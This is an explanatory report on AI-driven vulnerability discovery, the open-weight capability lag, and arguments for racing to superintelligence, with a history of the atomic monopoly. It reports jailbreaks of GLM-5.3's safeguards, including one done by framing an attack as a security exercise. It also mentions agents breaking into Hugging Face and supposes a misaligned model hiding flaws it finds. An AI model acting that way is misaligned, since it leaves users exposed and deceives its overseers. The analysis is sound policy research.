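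On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

The arrangement bound Anthropic and its partners but none of Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, by its own choice.

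### What they found and repaired

Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Mythos Preview found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to gain complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these before Anthropic described them.

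By June the first roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking the flaws, reporting them to the right people and writing fixes had replaced finding them as the slowest part of the work.

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much faster repairs can become. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The 271 repairs would have taken about nine months at the old rate of 30 a month, but less than three weeks at April's rate.

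### How much of this was due to the model?

In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working method of attacking through that flaw). Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

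The evidence on discovery is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Mozilla credits both better models and better methods of directing them.

The strongest grounds for scepticism come from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That is still valuable when reviewers have little time to check reports.

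The curl result is also encouraging for defenders because it suggests that careful auditing can leave a program with almost no flaws that current models are able to find. However, an earlier search of Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes, so one thorough search does not guarantee that a better model will find few new flaws.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes requests about hacking and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg 2026, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*). Glasswing partners, the American government and approved biology researchers received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions.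 The public release would have ended the head start only if attackers could get past the safeguards. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had built safeguards strong enough for such a release. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's tests found no universal way around the new safeguards.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a greater problem because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that these models trail the frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model on their index was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months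 in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time for defenders.

The length of the head start depends on which open model counts as Mythos Preview's equal. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats GLM-5.3 as comparable, which would make the head start less than five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The head start lasted about seven months if the open model has to match Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

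Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have such models within six to twelve months, but the first open ones arrived sooner.

### When the head start is long enough

Suppose defenders need two months to find a flaw, check it and write a patch. A head start of five to seven months then leaves owners three to five months to install it. The table shows how many machines would be safe when attackers get the capability, if owners update at regular intervals and their update dates are spread evenly. The two months and the update intervals are illustrative assumptions.

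| Owners install updates | Safe after a 5-month head start | Safe after a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 100% | 100% |
| Every 6 months | 50% | 83% |
| Every year | 25% | 42% |
| Every 3 years | 8% | 14% |

Either head start is long enough for a browser that updates itself every week, but too short for machines that owners update once a year. Each extra month spent checking and writing repairs would leave another 8 per cent of those machines exposed. Security cameras, door controls and industrial equipment are likely to fall into the lower rows. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open models to affect such systems most, because their owners often don't know what they have and rarely update it.

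A fix can also help attackers. Once a developer publishes corrected code, anyone can compare it with the old version and work out where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 from 21 Windows fixes, even though Windows source code is not public.

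Open models can now do this too. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Epoch AI, 2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out. For all six versions, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It did so within 48 hours each time, and once within 12, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. Firefox ships updates weekly, so an attacker who started as soon as a fix was public could have up to five or six days to use the exploit.

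The experiment has limits. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation, and a similar sum on Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Even so, once open models have caught up, a head start of several months does not protect users from this kind of attack, and defenders have only days to deal with each new flaw. Ament and colleagues advise defenders to keep fixes private until they can ship them.

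### What happened after open models caught up

In October 2026, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-sharing platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack; the Firefox attack, for example, still requires someone to visit the attacker's page.

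Lambert's evidence reveals little about what an open release in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for more than four months. The calm that followed could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without Glasswing. Black October is equally hard to interpret because defenders report flaws too, so a surge in reports can be a sign that they are finding and fixing more flaws.

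Attackers have used open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### Can defence keep up, and will the leaders be careful?

Defenders have some advantages in software, because they can search their own code for flaws before publishing it and one repair can protect millions of users. If their models are always several months ahead of the attackers' and they always finish repairs within that time, they can stay ahead indefinitely. Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders". But the experience so far covers only a few months, and by AISI's measurements the lag is shorter than it was in 2025.

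The strategy also needs every developer that reaches a dangerous capability early to hold it back. A single leading developer could end the head start for everyone by carelessly publishing its model's weights, and a thief could do the same by stealing them. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and trained the model to refuse malicious requests. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals after describing their attack as a security exercise.

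Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious people. This is a strong objection to restriction as a permanent policy, but a weaker one to Glasswing, which Anthropic designed on the assumption that the capability would spread.

### Biology and loss of control

The results in software may not carry over to biology. A developer can repair a program once and send the repair to every user within days, but nobody can update human bodies that way. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. Even this exceptionally fast development took almost eleven months, longer than any of the recent estimates of the open-weight lag. Manufacturing and distributing the doses took even longer.

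Finding a flaw in software is also a large part of fixing it, whereas knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous does not provide a treatment. Some defences, such as air filters and stockpiled masks, work against many pathogens, so governments could put them in place without waiting for a model to reveal a particular threat. That would probably take years, and dangerous open models may arrive sooner. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the ones it was given.

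Loss of control is a harder case because the danger may come from the careful developer's own system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. If the first dangerously misaligned model appears inside a leading company, defenders have no head start against it. Repaired software would still leave a rogue model fewer computers to hijack. But a new model might find flaws that its predecessors missed, and if defenders used it to search their code, it could leave some unreported.

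### Who chooses the defenders?

Anthropic decided which organisations could protect themselves first. It had a sensible reason for its choice, since a repair to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need such tools, and by June it had admitted about 200, or at most about 0.2 per cent of them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program" limited, at its launch, to a few major technology companies. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so early access could also help them against competitors.

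Z.ai used this as an argument for releasing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company said open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. This is close to Buterin's wish for decentralised protection, but an open release gives attackers the same tools on the same day. Wider access under supervision is a compromise. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that qualified security teams can apply for, though it still judges the applications itself. It has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be a better place for such work.

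Giving governments a larger role would not fully solve the problem. The American government has access to Mythos 5, and its agencies attack foreign computers as well as defending their own. An agency that finds a flaw in a rival's software may prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it, which would leave everyone else who runs that software exposed.

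## Getting there first: the case for an American or democratic lead

A first-mover strategy also depends on a head start, in this case over rival governments rather than criminals. Its supporters want the United States, or an alliance of democracies, to build superintelligence before China does and use the lead to make the world safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The White House has since made dominance in AI an official aim, and Anthropic has argued for a lead shared by democracies.

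### The argument step by step

The case begins with the expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects recursive self-improvement to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that if present trends continue for another year or two, AI will probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

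Whoever has such AI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner compares this advantage to the one American-led forces had in the Gulf War of 1991. Their technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and they won the ground war in 100 hours. They lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, for example by using better sensors to track its submarines.

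A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the size of the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. A three-month lead equals only two and a half years. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might still be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly, because the leader could have vastly superhuman AI while its rival's was still at human level.

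The next step in the argument is that rivals won't reliably cooperate. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". A government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads. Neither could gain much by secretly building a few more, but a secret AI project might give one side a decisive advantage.

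Aschenbrenner concludes that if somebody is going to win, it should be a country that others can trust with so much power. A dictator with superintelligence could rule indefinitely, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel. He prefers democracies mainly because they can notice and correct their mistakes, rather than because he thinks their values are correct. A large lead would also help with safety. The leader could give up part of it by pausing for six months, or by moving compute to alignment research, and still stay ahead. He thinks this is possible with a two-year lead, but that a leader only two months ahead would almost certainly keep racing.

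### Three versions

**A state project.** Aschenbrenner expects the leading AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort between late 2026 and 2028. The government might run it through contracts like the Pentagon's with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thinks no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and no company can keep Chinese spies out on its own. Close allies would join under a pact like the one Roosevelt and Churchill made to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

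He presents this mainly as a prediction. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. But *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that the same premises would apply to other technologies that never got such a project. By December 2026, the US government had signed a voluntary accord with the companies but had not merged them.

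**American dominance.** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves development to private companies. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The plan sets out more than 90 federal actions under these pillars, including help for companies that export American AI, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. Computer Weekly reported that President Trump's preamble calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and that the plan compares the contest to the race to the Moon. This aim covers AI of every kind and doesn't specify what the United States would do if one of its companies built superintelligence.

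**A coalition of democracies.** Amodei wants democratic countries to share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. Each country would keep control of its own affairs, and less democratic states could join once they met the coalition's standards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It warns that if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used the model to break into American infrastructure.

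Anthropic describes the contest as continuous, with no end point, while Aschenbrenner expects a moment when one side has clearly won. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the measures it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Tools for building a lead

Export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Companies need compute to run experiments as well as to train models, so a lead in chips should also produce better algorithms.

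Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls didn't prevent this training because they covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

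To close that gap, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion, but exempts many American-owned customers.

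The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, roughly three times what the MIRI team's calculation implies, because that calculation assumes chips always run at full speed. At DeepSeek's rate, 760 H100s would take about five months to repeat the run, and more than 40 years for one a hundred times larger. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough chips for small projects without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The effect will depend on how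 many licences officials grant.

Security against theft protects the part of the lead that doesn't come from chips. Aschenbrenner thought America's algorithms might soon be worth as much as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger, but someone could explain the main ideas in an hour-long call. Theft of model weights would be worse, because the thief would have the finished system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states. Aschenbrenner proposed that the government vet and monitor researchers and guard the data centres.

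American companies also want to stop distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. It wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal and to help American companies share information about it. Without distillation, rivals would have to do more of the research themselves. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) found disagreement about how much that would slow them. An American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

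State investment would speed up the leader rather than slow its rivals. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He feared China could outbuild the United States, because over the previous decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

### The lead in December 2026

In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index of AI ability, while the best American model scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the same model 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. A Mozilla report estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

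These figures compare models that anyone can download with products that American companies sell, so they only roughly measure the gap between the two countries. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger, but Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private, which would narrow it.

A lead of three or four months is far shorter than the argument requires. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is about four to eight times Raschka's figure. By Aschenbrenner's standards, the United States is much closer to the tight race he feared than to the comfortable lead he wanted. If the United States spent its whole 93-day lead on a six-month pause, it would end up about three months behind. Supporters can reply that the new chip rule has had no time to work, and that an advantage in compute will matter more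 as AI does more of the research.

### What would the leader do after winning?

The table shows what each version says about using the lead.

| Version | Lead wanted | Use of the lead for safety | Terms for rivals | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project | About two years | A pause of perhaps six months, or more compute for alignment | Non-interference, if they give up their own superintelligence projects | Peaceful uses, including for non-democracies |
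| AI Action Plan | Dominance, with no set length | No set pause | No offer | Exports of American AI |
| Coalition of democracies | 12 to 24 months | More room for safety rules, but no set pause | Membership if they meet its standards | Mainly among members |

None of the three says how the leader would know that its AI was safe. If alignment takes many years, as Lifland and MIRI's team expect, even a two-year lead will run out first. The leader would then have to accept defeat, deploy a system it did not trust, or negotiate with a rival that had caught up. It also needs its lead to impose rules on others, and each month of pausing reduces its power to do so.

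Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would have little choice but to accept, and the American promise of non-interference should discourage a last-minute attack. But if American superintelligence could overpower China, nobody could make the United States keep its promise, so China's leaders might prefer to attack while they still could.

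He calls this the only approach shown to work, citing the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs. But that agreement dates from 1968, almost two decades after the American atomic monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union co-sponsored it. The agreement is better evidence that two evenly matched rivals can restrain other countries than that a single leader can restrain its main rival.

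Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out how a state project would be organised or who would keep it in check. By Convergence Analysis's tests, all three versions are incomplete theories of victory, because they describe the safe end state in much less detail than how to get ahead.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. Under these assumptions, a state that races must avoid a war, keep control of its AI, and then keep its own political system intact.

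War is likely because a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to strike first. It might attack data centres or chip factories with hackers or conventional missiles, and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. The project would be too large to hide, and tight security wouldn't solve the problem. If China could steal the research, it would keep up and the United States would gain little by racing. If it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

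The first-mover case has a serious problem, because the large advantage it requires brings a danger of losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. If AI improved gradually, rivals could catch up or interfere before anyone had a decisive lead, so the argument for racing depends on a sudden leap in ability. Researchers would then have very little time to develop new safeguards, and even less if a shorter lead were enough for victory.

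If the United States did keep control of the system, a few officials or executives would hold the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make it much easier for them to stage a coup. A hurried, secret project would also give the public little chance to decide who should command the system, so the United States might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

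### Is a race inevitable?

Some supporters of racing accept these dangers but think they are unavoidable, because each side will cheat whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman reply that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their numerical example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racing state gets 2 and the other gets 0.

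If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, even very imperfect inspections could keep an agreement going.

The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning alone. If the value is 9 instead of 2, the government needs to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the value is above 10, it will always race. Aschenbrenner's account implies a high value for both countries, since he describes a China that wants to reshape the world order and an American victory that includes two years to make AI safe.

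Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing looks rational. An American government believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of setting the atmosphere on fire, which is less than a 30,000th of the 10 per cent risk in this case.

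The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is its optimism about inspections. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to ban because it would look different from civilian AI and play no part in the economy until it succeeds. In 2026, however, the companies closest to superintelligence were selling their models to the public and using the same models to speed up their own research. Inspectors would have to separate the commercial use from the research, as they would under the MIRI draft and Plan A.

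### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would stop a bid for dominance before it succeeded. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence alone, others would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the AI, and would disable the project. Because governments would expect this, none would try.

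Hendrycks and colleagues describe several steps that a government worried about a rival's AI project could take. It would start by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, but Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Burying the data centres to protect them would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

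Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists but that governments need to keep it stable. They say governments should tell one another which projects would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody sabotages ordinary services by mistake. They also want tight controls on chips, better security, and more chip factories in the United States. They oppose a monopoly on superintelligence but not American strength in AI. They intend the standoff to give governments time to reach agreements on verification.

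In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see. They would have to sabotage an AI project before the danger is visible, relying on what spies can learn about work that resembles ordinary commercial research. A government could attack a rival's economy for no reason if it acts too soon, or find that the rival has already won if it waits too long. If AI speeds up its own development, governments would have less time to decide. Sabotage may also only delay a rival, because copies of a model's weights can survive the destruction of a data centre.

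An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the fear of losing would overwhelm deterrence. Since the winner would take everything, each government would have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival did, a situation the essay calls the "suicide region". If that is right, the threat of sabotage might make matters worse, since a government that expected an attack would want to finish sooner.

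The threat of sabotage did not stop AI progress at American companies from accelerating sharply in 2026. China may not have seen commercial development as a bid for dominance, or it may have been unable or unwilling to act. Either way, deterrence depends on both sides knowing what would trigger an attack, and that is unclear.

### How supporters of a lead reply

*Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him for neglecting the option of a pause, for being too pessimistic about cooperation with China, and for being too optimistic about avoiding nuclear war. Its main complaint is that he puts national security ahead of humanity's safety. Aschenbrenner does recognise the danger of war. He expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike and wants the government to defend data centres against attack. But he thinks a close race would be more dangerous than a clear lead, because both sides would rush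 to deploy new weapons.

Anthropic's version looks less threatening because it seeks a lasting advantage rather than a final victory, but the difference may matter little to China. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If China's leaders believe him, a two-year American lead will frighten them almost as much as an open attempt at dominance.

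Supporters have a better answer to concerns about loss of control. Chip controls can widen the lead by slowing China without speeding up American companies, which avoids much of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe, at least until China responds. State investment lacks this advantage because it speeds up the most advanced developers. A government that wanted a lead for the sake of safety would therefore choose chip controls and security over a crash programme, and would commit in advance to using part of the lead for safety work.

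Supporters also expect a lead to make agreement easier. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Kokotajlo, however, guesses that a larger lead could make China more willing to negotiate but the United States less willing.

As for the concentration of power, Aschenbrenner points out that the American armed forces could already seize control of the country, and that laws, courts and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He trusts these institutions more than a company's board. His argument is weaker for an army of AI systems, since he warns that robot soldiers could be perfectly obedient to one leader. To reduce this risk, Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and make military AI answerable to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. Congress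 would have to pass such rules before anyone won the race, because the winner might be able to ignore them.

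## The American atomic monopoly and the failed plan for international control, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first bomb, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It had the kind of lead that first-mover strategies aim for, and some people urged it to use that lead to impose peace by force. In 1946 the American government instead offered to put atomic energy under international control. These four years therefore test both the first-mover and the coordination approach against the same rival.

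### The size of the arsenal

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had only a handful of bombs. The table compares the official totals, from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Official total | Explosive power of the official total (kilotons of TNT) | Gartner's figure |
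|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

By either count, the United States had fewer than 35 bombs in 1947, and even those were not ready for use. A history in the online archive of the human-rights group ICAAD estimates that in April 1947 the stockpile held parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. By the official figures, the United States built 123 bombs in 1949 alone, so the arsenal became large only as the monopoly was ending.

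In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, said that only a few officials and officers knew whether the United States had five atomic bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

### What the bombs could and could not compel

Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union. He turned to cooperation in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI study *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

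Several generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never did. Voters were tired of war and wanted the troops home. American planners did not know where most Soviet atomic facilities were. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilising, and would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe think such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries, or more, though they admit they have no clear source for these numbers.

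The bombs were more useful for deterrence than for forcing disarmament, and American officials counted on them to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Deterrence only required the Soviet Union to stay where it was, while disarmament would have required Stalin to abandon a programme he thought vital and let foreigners check that he had done so.

### Russell's proposal and Einstein's objection

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing *The Atomic Bomb* three days after the destruction of Hiroshima, and a Glasgow newspaper published it on 18 August 1945. Russell's first choice was an international authority that would own all uranium, have the sole right to make atomic bombs, and command enough troops to protect them. He feared that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it.

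Russell's second choice was for the United States to use its "temporary superiority" to insist that every other country disarm unless it joined a close military alliance with the United States. If this took one or two wars, he expected them to be brief and to end in American victory. He doubted that the US government would do it, because he thought it had too much respect for international justice. Russell foresaw that the monopoly would be short, but he could not have known how few bombs the United States had, and his confidence in a brief war looks misplaced.

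On 1 September Russell wrote in a letter that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it, according to the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. Scholars disagree about whether he later did. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat whose purpose was to prevent war. Perkins (1994) calls the same position a conditional form of advocating preventive war. Russell told the BBC in 1959 that the charge that he had advocated preventive war was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996). The two readings are close in practice, because a government that threatens war must be prepared to fight if its rival refuses its terms. If Stalin had refused in 1946, the United States, which had nine bombs, would have had to start a war or admit that it was bluffing.

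Like Russell, Albert Einstein wanted a world government able to prevent wars by force (Blitz, 2000, *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*). But in 1947 the two men disagreed about the roles the United States and the Soviet Union should play and about what to do first.

Einstein's essay *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) argues that American policy had made an agreement on international control less likely. The lack of an agreement might do the United States no military harm while it alone had the bomb, but would hurt it badly once another country could make bombs in quantity, because American industry and population were concentrated in cities. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on a lead, since the leader should compare an agreement with its position once it has lost the lead. Russell could have replied that this future vulnerability was why the United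 States should act at once.

### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, much sooner than most American officials expected. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had estimated that the American lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. That was about right, counting from Hiroshima. But in March 1946, less than three and a half years before the Soviet test, both men signed a letter doubting whether any country other than Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five years. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

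General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the bomb), was especially confident in the American lead. He likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He also believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, and the United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's best deposits. Like today's controls on AI chips, this effort aimed to keep a scarce input from a rival, but the Soviet Union obtained enough uranium anyway. Many officials were so sure of the lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

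Espionage shortened Soviet work on the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information to the Soviet Union, and Stalin decided to copy the American method. According to a Wilson Center account of Soviet spying, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, drew up requests for technical information and assessed what came back.

The American government also gave some of it away in the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb's development that it published six days after Hiroshima. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had supported publication, partly to justify the cost of the project. For the second edition, he removed a passage about a problem in the Hanford reactors, but Soviet readers compared the editions and noticed the change.

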